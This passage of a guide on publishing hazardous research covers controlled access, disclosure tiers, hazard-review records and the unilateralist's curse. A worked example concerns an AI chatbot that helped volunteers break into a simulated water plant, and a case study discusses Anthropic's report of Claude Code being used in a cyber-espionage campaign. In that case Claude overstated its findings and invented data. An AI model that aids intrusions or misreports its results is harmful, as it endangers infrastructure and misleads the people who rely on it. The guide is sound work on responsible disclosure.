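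Jake Beal of RTX BBN asked early on whom the group could safely tell. The group decided that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be included. This is a sensible use of marginal uplift, since such people would learn little they couldn't find out for themselves. But the rule doesn't test whether they can keep a secret, so authors who adopt it should still ask new members to accept the same terms as everyone else.

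*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the updated screening software was much better at detecting the sequences most likely to be harmful. Nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. Microsoft says the updates have been adopted globally, but doesn't say how many companies installed them.

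Microsoft and Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies, had already drafted a report on the pilot project when the group had to decide what to publish. The report appeared in 2024 after long arguments about its risks. James Diggans of Twist described the review at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). The reviewers' opinions varied widely and seemed to depend on each person's tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied.

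For the full paper, Horvitz's team spent weeks consulting government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that other scientists could repeat the work and build on it, while others wanted as little detail as possible. The team submitted a cautious version to *Science*, which rejected it because the description was too vague to reproduce the study. Horvitz told *The Tech* that he wasn't surprised, because the team had kept the description vague to stop bad actors from reproducing the designs.

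*Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025, two years after the workshop. By then the authors had arranged a way for qualified researchers to apply for the missing data and methods. The work on the software took only ten months of those two years, so authors planning something similar may not be able to publish as soon as the fix is ready.

Diggans concluded that the field needs a shared vocabulary for information hazards, so that reviewers don't misunderstand each other. At EvolutionaryScale, which makes AI models for protein research, outside experts agreed fairly readily on what the company should release. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, who also spoke at the workshop, thought this might be because the company had told them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks rather than imagined ones. That instruction would shorten arguments, but it could also exclude the unlikely, severe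 events that research on catastrophic risk is about. Authors can get some of the benefit without excluding those events by asking each reviewer to name the attacker, the step the attacker is missing and the harm, however unlikely the whole sequence is.

### How the access system works

Controlled access means giving sensitive data or methods only to vetted people under an agreement. For the Paraphrase Project, the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) decides who gets access. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material. A committee of biosecurity experts judges whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material they will receive, which includes a promise of non-disclosure.

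The material is in several tiers, with low-risk summaries in the lowest, sensitive technical data in the middle ones, and the most critical software in the highest. A statistician checking a detection rate therefore doesn't have to receive the software that produced the sequences.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system indefinitely. Horvitz modelled this on Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, whose endowment is meant to fund it for as long as the university exists. Under the arrangement, IBBIS can also release material once it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can't continue. Such provisions are easy to overlook, but without them a dataset can stay restricted for decades because the only person who could release it has changed jobs.

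Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. The arrangement provides a trusted place to keep sensitive methods, which the American advisers on the H5N1 papers lacked.

By November 2026, neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appeared to have published how many people had applied for access to the restricted material, how many the committee had approved, or how long a decision took. There also seems to be no published replication based on that material. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee refuses nearly everyone or approves every good request within a week. A short annual report with these numbers and any known leaks would largely show how well the system works, without revealing anything hazardous.

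IBBIS also has a conflict of interest, because it employs one of the paper's authors, Tessa Alexanian, and received its endowment from the employer of two others. Nothing suggests that it has treated critics unfairly, but a researcher who suspects that the paper is wrong has to request the evidence from an organisation with a stake in the paper. Authors who set up something similar should state in the agreement that nobody will be refused for wanting to criticise the work, and have someone with no ties to the paper hear appeals.

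Controlled access can also favour people who already have a university post and a well-known supervisor. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, suggested at the National Academies workshop that scientists with fewer resources should help design the rules. One partial remedy is to offer different kinds of access as well as different levels of clearance. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on biological and nuclear risks, argues that a supervised online interface can widen access to a tool. Users send requests and get results but never hold a copy of the tool.

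The water-plant team could do something similar without an endowment. A researcher who doubts the two-thirds figure could send the team an analysis to run on the restricted data and receive only the resulting numbers. This costs little, but the researcher has to trust that the team ran the analysis honestly. An independent host for the data is therefore better, if the team can find one. A university unit that already stores confidential medical records is a reasonable place to ask.

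### Five options and what readers can check

Authors can choose a different option for each item, and most sensitive papers end up using several.

| Option | Example from the water-plant draft | What readers can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | The statistical test and the summary of past incidents | Everything, including by repeating the work |
| Publish without selected details | Where volunteers got stuck, in general terms | The reasoning and the remaining figures, but they can't repeat the experiment |
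| Use controlled access | The most effective prompts and the list of failed approaches | Vetted readers can repeat the work, and everyone else relies on what they report |
| Delay | The class of request that the safeguards miss | Only that a finding exists, until the authors release the rest |
| Do not publish | The safeguard that small water companies often lack | Nothing |

**Publishing in full** should be the default. Anthony Gitter, who develops biological AI tools at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued at the National Academies workshop for openness unless there is a very specific need for control. Full publication can be right even when the subject is alarming. The scientists who warned in 2024 about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, published their report in full.

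**Leaving out details** works best when researchers can publish their evidence without giving readers the dangerous capability. Navaie compares this with the way drug companies publish trial protocols and side effects but not how to manufacture the drug. Doctors can still judge the trial. The water-plant team can likewise publish its recruitment method, its scoring rules and every volunteer's finishing time without including any prompts.

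Harmless substitutes can replace some of the material left out. EvolutionaryScale shows what its models can do by testing them on peaceful tasks. The team could print prompts about a fictional machine that resembles nothing in a real plant, to show readers how the volunteers used the chatbot. The team should say that these prompts are substitutes and whether they worked as well as the real ones.

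Removing material can hurt defenders too. EvolutionaryScale left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for one of its models, and the model became worse at some tasks that matter for vaccine development. Cutting a paragraph from a paper can cause the same problem if an engineer needed it. Before cutting a passage, authors should ask who would have used it for protection and whether they can send it to those people privately.

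**Controlled access** makes sense when the hidden material is both hazardous and necessary for checking an important claim, as with the list of failed approaches. If the team tried forty approaches and reports only the best, the two-thirds figure may partly reflect luck, and a statistician would want to see the other thirty-nine. But controlled access is expensive. Jamie Yassif of NTI told the workshop that small research groups can't afford to build such systems, and that governments will have to help pay. Access is also of little use as a check if nobody uses it, so authors should try to find at least one outside researcher to repeat the main analysis before publication, and should report the result.

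**Delay** is right when the danger will shrink by a known date, usually because someone is preparing a fix. Readers can't check the withheld part in the meantime, but the authors can make later changes to it detectable. Navaie suggests publishing a hash of each important file, which is a short code calculated from its contents. When the authors release the file, anyone can recalculate the code and see whether even one character has changed. A matching code doesn't show that the contents are correct. Authors shouldn't publish the hash of a very short text, such as a single prompt, because someone could guess the text and use the code to confirm the guess.

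**Not publishing** is the right choice when the item helps attackers, the defenders who need it are few enough to tell directly, and no important claim depends on it. The team can write to the water companies' trade association about the missing safeguard and leave it out of the paper. If the main finding falls into this group, the team may have nothing to publish. Gitter pointed out that some research may be too harmful to do at all, which is much easier to decide before anyone has spent a year on it.

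### Matching the claim to the evidence

Authors who withhold evidence often don't weaken the claims that depended on it. To prevent this, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose supplementing the claim inventory with three tiers of disclosure, each limiting how much a paper can claim.

In the public tier, the authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for rerunning the test, so the claim can carry as much weight as any other experimental result. In the controlled tier, a confidential panel or approved auditor examines the material, and the authors publish a summary, their reasons for withholding the rest, and a statement of what the reviewers examined. The claim can be strong but must be qualified. In the restricted tier, even confidential reviewers cannot see the evidence. The authors must explain why and may use the claim only as background.

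Right-scaling means weakening a public claim to match the evidence that readers can check. It can apply even when authors are completely sure of their result, because a reader who can't examine the evidence has no reason to be as sure.

In the earlier case, the water-plant team tries its prompts 60 times after the developer's fix, and every attempt fails. The draft says, "The new safeguard stops the chatbot from helping intruders." Each of the three tiers would have a different version.

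| Tier | The claim as the team could print it |
|---|---|
| Public | The new safeguard blocked all 60 of our attempts on the version of 20 May. The prompts and scoring rules are in the appendix. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably below 5%. |
| Controlled | The new safeguard blocked all 60 of our attempts on the version of 20 May. An independent evaluator examined the prompts, repeated the test and got the same result. The prompts aren't public, and neither test covered long conversations. |
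| Restricted | In tests that nobody outside our team has examined, the new safeguard seemed to block the requests we had reported. Nobody should rely on this when deciding whether the chatbot is safe. |

Even the public version no longer contains the word "stops". The team could use that version only if the prompts were safe to print, which is doubtful while they might still work on other companies' chatbots. So the team would probably look for an evaluator and use the second version.

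In the invented paper that Vishwarupe and colleagues use to illustrate their inventory, a confidential panel accepts that the tested model stayed below the danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts. But the panel notices that the AI model that scored the answers disagreed with most human judges on about 8% of a sample of 200. If that rate held for all 2,400 answers, about 190 scores would be in doubt, and the authors hadn't allowed for this when they compared the result with the threshold. Someone who read only the public summary could not have found the problem.

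Authors might be tempted to pick the most convenient tier. For example, a laboratory could call its evidence too dangerous to share when it is merely embarrassing. Under the proposal, conference reviewers would check whether the tier suits the claim, and the panel could order the authors to release material that isn't really sensitive. A paper whose main result sits in the restricted tier wouldn't qualify as an empirical safety paper.

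The proposal is mostly about reassuring claims, such as "this model is below the threshold". Right-scaling suits those well, because it is safer for readers to ignore a reassurance that nobody can check. It is harder to apply to warnings. A team that has found a real danger but can't show the evidence would have to describe it as background, and the people at risk might then do nothing. The Paraphrase Project avoided this by giving the evidence to the companies that had to act on it, well before the public heard anything. Authors with a warning that readers can't check should do the same, and keep the public wording modest.

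### Whether confidential panels can be trusted

Critics of controlled review rightly warn that a secret panel may leak what it sees or come under the influence of the companies it judges. Few people understand these tests, and many of those who do have worked for the large AI developers, taken money from them, or hope to do so.

Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and propose rules in response. A panel would have five to seven members serving fixed three-year terms. Members couldn't judge a paper by someone they had written with in the past five years, or by an organisation that had funded them in the past two. They would read the material in a secure environment, keep no local copies, and leave a record every time they opened a file. Each review would end with a public statement of 200 to 500 words giving the panel's verdict, its reservations and the names of any members who had stood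 aside.

The rules have at least one gap. Staff of an independent evaluator could join a panel if no single developer supplied most of the evaluator's funding. An organisation that got 45% of its income from each of two developers would qualify, despite having a strong financial reason not to displease either. The main text of the proposal is stricter and limits panels to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes. Authors setting up their own panel should follow that version. But strict rules shrink an already small pool of candidates, so an independent panel may lack people who know the subject.

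The reply is weaker on leaks. A record of who opened a file helps identify who leaked it, but can't undo the leak. The proposal's small scale may be its best safeguard, since a trial would cover at most five papers a year. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each paper would take 40 to 60 hours of panel time, or 200 to 300 hours for five. They would also send each paper to the host that knows its subject best, such as a government institute or a specialist evaluator. Each host would then hold fewer papers, but attackers would have more targets.

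The best argument for a review panel is that if nobody outside a company may see the evidence, the company can publish "our model is safe" and readers have no way to check it. A panel with some ties to industry, whose members must sign a public list of reservations, is better than that. But a panel is worth using only when the claim matters enough to justify showing the material to more people. For a minor claim, researchers can weaken the wording and show the evidence to nobody.

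### Recording who decided and why

Readers learn almost nothing from "We withheld some details for security reasons", and authors can use the same sentence to hide a mistake. In July 2026 Navaie proposed a procedure that would let others challenge decisions to withhold details. At least three people would make each decision: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. They would complete and sign a record with five parts. For the water-plant team's list of failed approaches, the record might read as follows.

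| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse it, how, and on what scale | A criminal group with good programmers and no experience of industrial equipment could avoid months of wasted effort before attacking one plant |
| How plausible this is, and how much harm to expect | Unlikely in any one year, but a town could lose its water for several days |
| Whether anything would reduce the danger | Publishing the number of failures of each general kind would keep much of the scientific value |
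| How much to release | The numbers go in the paper, and vetted researchers can apply for the list |
| When to look again | 1 June 2028, or earlier if a similar list appears elsewhere |

If any part is missing, the restriction shouldn't be approved. The full record can stay private, but a public log would list the kind of material withheld, the level of restriction, the review date and the names of those who signed. Navaie wants names because a committee member who has to defend a decision in person is likely to think harder about it. Anyone who disagrees would also know whom to ask.

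An outsider could object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the review date has passed without any action. A second committee would then review the decision. At least half its members would have had no part in the original decision, so the original members couldn't outvote them. In a committee of three, two would have to be new. This committee would be more independent than the appeal committee in the cryptography scheme, where the government appointed every member.

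The procedure has risks that Navaie doesn't discuss at length. Each new member is another person who has seen the hazardous material. An attacker could use a public list of signatories to choose whose computer to break into, so members shouldn't keep copies. Someone who reads a log entry for "a list of unsuccessful attack methods" also learns that the list exists and who has it. The hazard reviewer should read the entry before it appears, and may want it to read only "supplementary data".

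Nobody has tested the procedure. Navaie describes the wider code it belongs to as a proposal that still needs validation. So far, two people have scored three papers against the code and agreed fairly well, but this doesn't show whether a committee would make better decisions about hazards. Authors can still adopt the five parts at little risk, since filling them in takes perhaps an hour and they should have the answers anyway. The review date is the most valuable part, because authors who restrict something seldom have any other reason to think about it again.

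### When one reviewer objects and four don't

Several teams may have the same hazardous finding, and any of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the finding is then too likely to be published, even if every team means well. This is called the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose five teams have found something that really is too dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. In general, with N teams that each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance is:

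1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With twenty teams it would be 88%. The decision falls to the most optimistic team, which in a large group is usually too optimistic, even if no team is careless or selfish.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The teams can share their information and reasoning, although sharing may itself spread the hazard. A team that can't contact the others can ask how it would judge the finding if it knew that everyone else had decided against publishing, since only then does its own decision change anything. In one version of their model, a team that alone holds the finding should publish whenever it expects more good than harm. If four teams hold it, each should publish only if its estimate of the net benefit is above zero by at least the typical size of an error. The teams can also agree to follow a majority vote. In the example with five teams, the majority is wrong only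 if at least three teams make a mistake, which has a less than 1% chance of happening.

The water-plant team should therefore consider why nobody has published a list like theirs before. Perhaps nobody else has made one, or others thought it too uninteresting to publish. But if another laboratory did the same work and deliberately withheld it, the team needs to learn why, if they can ask without revealing their list.

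#### What this means for a panel of reviewers

The model doesn't support obeying every reviewer who objects, because reviewers can't publish the draft themselves and so aren't in the position of the five teams. Letting any one of them block an item creates the opposite problem, which Bostrom and colleagues also describe. If each of five reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a harmless item dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%. Diggans saw something like this when the most cautious reviewers had the greatest say over the report on the pilot project.

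When four reviewers call an item safe and one calls it dangerous, a simple vote count is a poor guide because it assumes that all five know the subject equally well. Suppose the authors start out thinking the item is as likely to be safe as dangerous. If each reviewer is independently right 90% of the time, the item is 729 times as likely to be safe as dangerous (0.9³ ÷ 0.1³). But if the objector is still right 90% of the time and the other four are guessing, their answers provide no information, and the item is 90% likely to be dangerous.

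On the water-plant panel, the incident responder is the only reviewer who knows what gangs have tried and where they gave up. If she objects to the list, the academic's and the engineer's approval matters little. If the academic objects and the responder doesn't, the team should give the objection much less weight than one from her, unless the academic has noticed something the responder missed.

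When only one reviewer objects to an item, the authors can hold it back and carry on with the rest of the paper. They ask the objector to write down who would misuse the item and what they would gain from it. If it is safe, they show this reason to the other reviewers and ask whether it changes their minds. A second hazard reviewer with similar knowledge then reads the item without being told how the panel split. If the second reviewer agrees with the objection, the authors restrict or remove the item. If not, and the objector can't identify anyone who would gain from it, the authors can publish it and keep a record of the disagreement.

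#### Where the model fails

The 41% figure holds only if the teams make independent mistakes. Teams that trained in the same departments and read the same papers will tend to make the same mistakes. If their judgments were identical, the chance of publication would fall to 10%, because five teams would be no more likely to make the mistake than one. But a majority vote would then also be wrong 10% of the time, so asking five similar people would be no safer than asking one. This is a good reason to choose reviewers from different professions.

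The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good. Researchers who publish first get credit, jobs and grants, and those who stay silent usually get nothing, so mistakes may be more likely than if researchers relied on honest judgment alone. The model also includes only two choices, acting or not acting. A team that can warn defenders, cut a paragraph or use controlled access may avoid most of the harm without keeping the whole finding secret.

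A more general objection is that unilateral action has often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history if everyone had followed it. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, builds on this concession to argue that society should welcome people like Ellsberg. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past were often too deferential for other reasons. Modern science rewards originality, so scientists today may need less encouragement to depart from the consensus.

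The objection is a good one when someone wants to suppress an unwelcome conclusion. A researcher who finds that a company's safeguard doesn't work shouldn't stay silent because four colleagues would prefer it. The objection is much weaker when applied to a list of attack methods. Ellsberg had to release the documents because the public needed to see what officials had written, but the water-plant team can publish all its conclusions about chatbots and intruders while keeping the list private.

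## Presenting the work and answering criticism

Critics tend to accuse researchers who study AI and catastrophe of exaggerating, instructing attackers, hiding evidence, or serving their own or their funders' interests. Researchers can answer most of these charges in the paper itself, but answering one can invite another. For example, if the water-plant team leaves its prompts out of the paper, the paper becomes less useful to intruders but also harder to check.

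### The charge that it exaggerates

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It reported that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a handful of them. Its most striking claim was that AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

It isn't clear what this is a percentage of. The full report gives it as a share of the "tactical" work, and the shorter version on Anthropic's website gives it as a share of the whole campaign. A month later, Logan Graham of Anthropic told Congress that it was a share of the work that "previously required humans", according to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The differences matter because people did some of the most difficult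 work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software that gave Claude its tasks, which humans did. Building it was certainly part of the campaign, but may not count as "tactical" work.

The full report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time was between about 1% and 14%, whereas Anthropic estimates that humans did 10 to 20% of the total effort. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but didn't explain how it turned these into a percentage.

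A few drafting rules would prevent most complaints like this, and one is that the title should be no stronger than the main result. When a House committee asked Anthropic to testify, it called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the headline of its press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). That wording is closer than "AI-orchestrated" to what Klein described, since people reviewed Claude's work at several points before it could continue.

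Every uplift figure should come with a description of its comparison group. Klein estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people, but he didn't say what tools they would have had. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, complained that readers couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have done. Readers also can't interpret the water-plant team's "two thirds of the time" unless they know whether the other volunteers had a search engine.

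Authors should also distinguish what they tested from what they expect. Anthropic studied a well-resourced group but wrote that less experienced groups "can now potentially perform large-scale attacks of this nature". That is a forecast, but "can now" makes it look like a finding. A clearer version would be, "We studied one well-resourced group. We expect less skilled groups to manage this by the end of next year."

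The strongest objection belongs in the body of the paper, next to the result it applies to. Anthropic did this fairly well when it acknowledged in its executive summary that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check Claude's work.

Critics can fairly call a paper exaggerated if someone who reads only the title and summary will believe something the results don't support, as happened with the MIT Sloan ransomware paper. If a critic unfairly attacks a claim the authors never made, the authors should still find out where the critic got it.

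### The charge that it instructs attackers

Researchers can be criticised just for announcing that something dangerous is possible. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and published a supporting 300-page technical report. They included their reasons for making it public.

The statement concedes that publication draws attention to a destructive possibility, which isn't always the best way to deal with a threat. The first reason for publishing is that well-meaning scientists would probably have made mirror bacteria eventually if nobody had objected. Funders had supported work towards that goal, and the J. Craig Venter Institute's press release *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024) notes that several of the authors had once shared it.

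The second reason concerns deliberate misuse. Making mirror bacteria within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and years of work. A malicious group couldn't do this alone, so the authors think the warning gives it very little it can use in the near term. The warning also reaches the scientists and funders whose unwitting help such a group would need. They can keep mirror bacteria difficult to make by not developing certain components and by monitoring key materials, but they have to agree on this while making the bacteria is still difficult.

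The first reason is convincing because the authors could have privately warned the few laboratories that openly wanted to make mirror bacteria, but not everyone who might contribute to the technology over the next thirty years.

The second reason is weaker. The report will still be available in 2045, when the work may be much easier, so the argument holds only if scientists and governments use the time until then. It also justifies the warning but not all 300 pages. Convincing immunologists and ecologists presumably required the detail, but a statement of reasons should defend it separately.

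The early response was encouraging. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health in spring 2025 that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in signing a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. The US National Academies had also begun an independent study.

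This account comes from the people who issued the warning. Scientists also give up little by renouncing something at least a decade away. It will be harder to agree on which mirror molecules researchers may still make, since some could become medicines. The people who issued the warning acknowledged that nobody had yet settled where to set that limit or how to enforce it. Criticism is most likely to come from chemists whose own work is close to the limit.

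Neither reason would justify printing the water-plant team's prompts. An intruder could use them immediately, and the team can reach the developer and the water companies privately. The charge is fair whenever a paper contains something that attackers can use soon and defenders don't need to see in print. The team can answer it with a short statement:

> We are publishing the overall result because water companies can act on it now by making sure operators can switch to manual control. We left out material that an intruder could use and that no water company needs. We warned the chatbot's developer 90 days before publication, and a specialist in attacks on industrial systems checked this version for hazards.

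### The charge that it hides its evidence

Security practitioners read a report like Anthropic's partly to find out whether the same attacker has been in their own systems. They look for indicators of compromise, such as the attacker's web addresses and the digital fingerprints of its files, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, who also led the criticism of the MIT Sloan paper, wrote that defenders could do nothing with the report and that existing tools already detect the techniques it describes. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes another practitioner who wanted to know which tools the attackers used, what they stole, and how to recognise an AI agent on a network. SC Media pointed out that Anthropic hadn't explained how it identified the group as Chinese, and that no government agency had publicly confirmed it.

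Other companies had published more. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had described a group it thought was using language models. Volexity listed indicators and explained its reasoning, which was based on the group's nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given its indicators to technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it had sharing agreements, but didn't want to release them to the public. The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. In December, Graham told Congress more about the attribution. He said the attackers had used a sophisticated network to hide their identity, had chosen targets that matched those of earlier Chinese operations, and had kept Chinese working hours, including lunch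 breaks and national holidays. The working hours are weak evidence, since a careful impostor could copy them. The network is probably the best evidence, but the public hasn't seen the details.

The critics combined two complaints that need different answers. The first was that defenders wanted indicators, and sharing these privately is reasonable if organisations without an agreement can also ask for them. The second was the lack of evidence that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Indicators wouldn't have shown how much AI did, because a list of web addresses doesn't reveal whether a person or an AI was acting. To check the figure, someone outside Anthropic would have had to read a sample of the logs. This complaint is the fairer one, because the report gave no sign that anyone outside had done so. OpenAI allowed a similar check in 2026, when it let METR and Redwood Research examine its agents'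 records after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Later events have made Anthropic's general claim much easier to believe. At the December hearing, Royal Hansen of Google testified that attackers had begun using malware that calls language models while it runs, though he called this "still nascent". In 2026 the security companies Sysdig and Bitdefender each reported an attack carried out partly by an AI agent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes more cases reported by Anthropic, in which AI carried out or directed most of the operations. Because these cases also come from Anthropic, they can't independently confirm its 2025 report. Anthropic also notes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it chose notable rather than typical cases. None of this verifies the percentage or the attackers' identity.

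Authors criticized for withholding evidence can respond with a short statement beside the claim. As in the controlled tier, they should give their reasons and name who outside the team has examined the evidence. They should also explain how a defender or researcher can request it. If nobody outside the team has examined the evidence, they should scale the claim to what they can show. Anthropic could have written most of this statement in a few sentences on the first day, since it had already shared its indicators when Klein spoke to CyberScoop.

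### The charge that it serves its authors' or funders' interests

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed Anthropic's paper as one of several "dubious studies" meant to get open-source models regulated out of existence, and other critics called the paper marketing.

The paper doesn't recommend restricting open-source models, but it does advise security teams to use AI for defence, and Anthropic sells AI. At the December hearing, Graham also used the incident to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta gave away models that restrictions on open-source AI might have affected. Readers who rejected a claim just because the person making it had an interest would have to ignore both sides.

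As with Safe Security's ties to the MIT Sloan paper, an interest in the result is only a reason to check it. A charge of self-interest is therefore fair when the conclusion suits the authors and nobody else can check it, as was true of Anthropic's 80 to 90% figure. Authors can best answer the charge with evidence that outsiders can examine, but they should also disclose their interests fully.

The mirror bacteria researchers were in a better position, since several were arguing against their own earlier ambitions, but they still had interests to declare. According to the *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* announcement, Open Philanthropy helped to support the work. Open Philanthropy, three other foundations and Patrick Collison now support the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which coordinates efforts to deal with the risk. The press release gives an address at the Fund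 for inquiries but doesn't name its funders. Naming them there would have saved reporters from having to look them up.

A disclosure should cover anything that would embarrass the authors if a critic found it first, including free access to models and funders with a known view on the subject. The water-plant team might write:

> Our funder makes grants to reduce risks from AI and has argued publicly for stricter rules. It did not see this paper before publication. The chatbot's developer gave us free access to its model and commented on a draft. One of us advises a company that sells security services to utilities.

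Acknowledgements can mislead readers in a similar way. "We thank leading security experts for reviewing this paper" borrows the reviewers' reputations without revealing what they thought. This version is longer but fairer to everyone:

> We thank A. Osei and R. Lindqvist for reading parts of the 11 May draft. Osei read the description of the simulation. Lindqvist read the results and the forecast, and thinks the forecast is too high. Neither has approved the paper, and any mistakes are ours.

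### One abstract, before and after

The water-plant team's first title was "AI Lets Criminals Shut Down Water Supplies". The abstract read:

> AI has made it possible for criminals to attack our water supply. We show that chatbots cut the time required to attack critical infrastructure by a third. Existing safeguards offer no meaningful protection. Governments must act now, because within two years gangs will be able to carry out attacks that only states can carry out today. Leading security experts reviewed our findings.

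The revised title is "A Chatbot Shortened Break-Ins at a Simulated Water Plant with No Operators":

> Twelve volunteers with a chatbot and a search engine took 6 hours on average to break into the control system of a simulated water plant. Twelve with only a search engine took 9 hours. The ratio of the two times was 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.95. The simulation had no operators to notice an intruder and take manual control, so the time saved at a real plant may be much smaller. The developer has since changed the chatbot's safeguards, and the new ones blocked all 60 of our later attempts. An independent evaluator repeated that test. Separately, we asked four specialists how likely it is that, by the end of 2028, criminals without state support will interfere with a control system and so cut off water to at least 10,000 people for a day or more. Their answers ranged from 3% to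 15%, and our own estimate is 15%. Small water companies should check this year that their operators can run each plant by hand.

The revised abstract is more than twice as long, and a conference's word limit might force the team to move the safeguard test into the body of the paper. The abstract should still mention the comparison group and the absence of operators, because without them readers will misunderstand the main result. The new recommendation is stronger than "Governments must act now" because a manager can act on it.

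### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

Authors often leave out uncertainty because they think readers will trust them less if they include it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Participants read short news-like texts containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a range, and others saw it with a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower.

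In the first experiment, 1,122 people rated their trust in the number on a seven-point scale. Their trust averaged 4.52 when the number appeared alone, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two averages could be due to chance. Trust in the report's writers averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19 respectively.

Combining the four online experiments gave the following effects, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

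| What readers saw beside the figure | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment used a live article on the BBC News website, with 1,531 readers. Some saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others saw the same rate followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians didn't measurably fall. In the online experiments, adding only "estimated" or "around" had no detectable effect on how uncertain people thought the number was, so one such word isn't a reliable way to communicate uncertainty.

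In an experiment on migration figures, participants who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less overall, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty in much the same way as everyone else.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 10,519 people in several countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. A numerical range slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source. Further studies got similar results for predictions of COVID-19 figures, which are a little closer to what AI researchers publish.

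These studies are reassuring, but they have limits. Most of the figures they tested were official statistics with fairly narrow ranges, whereas the water-plant forecast runs from 3% to 15% and depends on four people's judgment. The experiments also measured trust, not whether anyone acted on the information. An official might trust a paper completely and still decide that a 3% risk doesn't need attention yet. Authors can be confident that an honest range won't ruin their reputation, and that it is much safer than writing "there is some uncertainty around this estimate". Giving both a central figure and a range worked best in these studies.

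### Releasing the paper

More people will read the press summary than the paper, so one of the reviewers should compare the numbers in the two. Anthropic originally wrote in its web summary that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". The full report describes thousands of requests, made at several per second, so the summary overstated the rate by a factor of hundreds. A reviewer comparing the two documents would probably have caught the error.

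Even accurate summaries change as other people retell them. CyberScoop's opening sentence had the attackers breaching at least 30 organisations, when Anthropic had reported about thirty targets and a handful of successes. Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, described the targets as American, although Anthropic had described them as global. A question-and-answer page published on the same day can prevent some of this. The water-plant team's page should answer the questions whose wrong answers would be most alarming:

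- Did anyone break into a real plant? No.
- Can a chatbot now cut off a town's water? We didn't test that.
- Does the method still work? Not in our tests of the version of 20 May.
- Why haven't you published the prompts? An intruder could use them.
- Who disagrees with you? One reviewer thinks our forecast is too high, and we print her reasons.

The hazard reviewer should read this page too, because authors can easily reveal in a friendly answer what they carefully removed from the paper.

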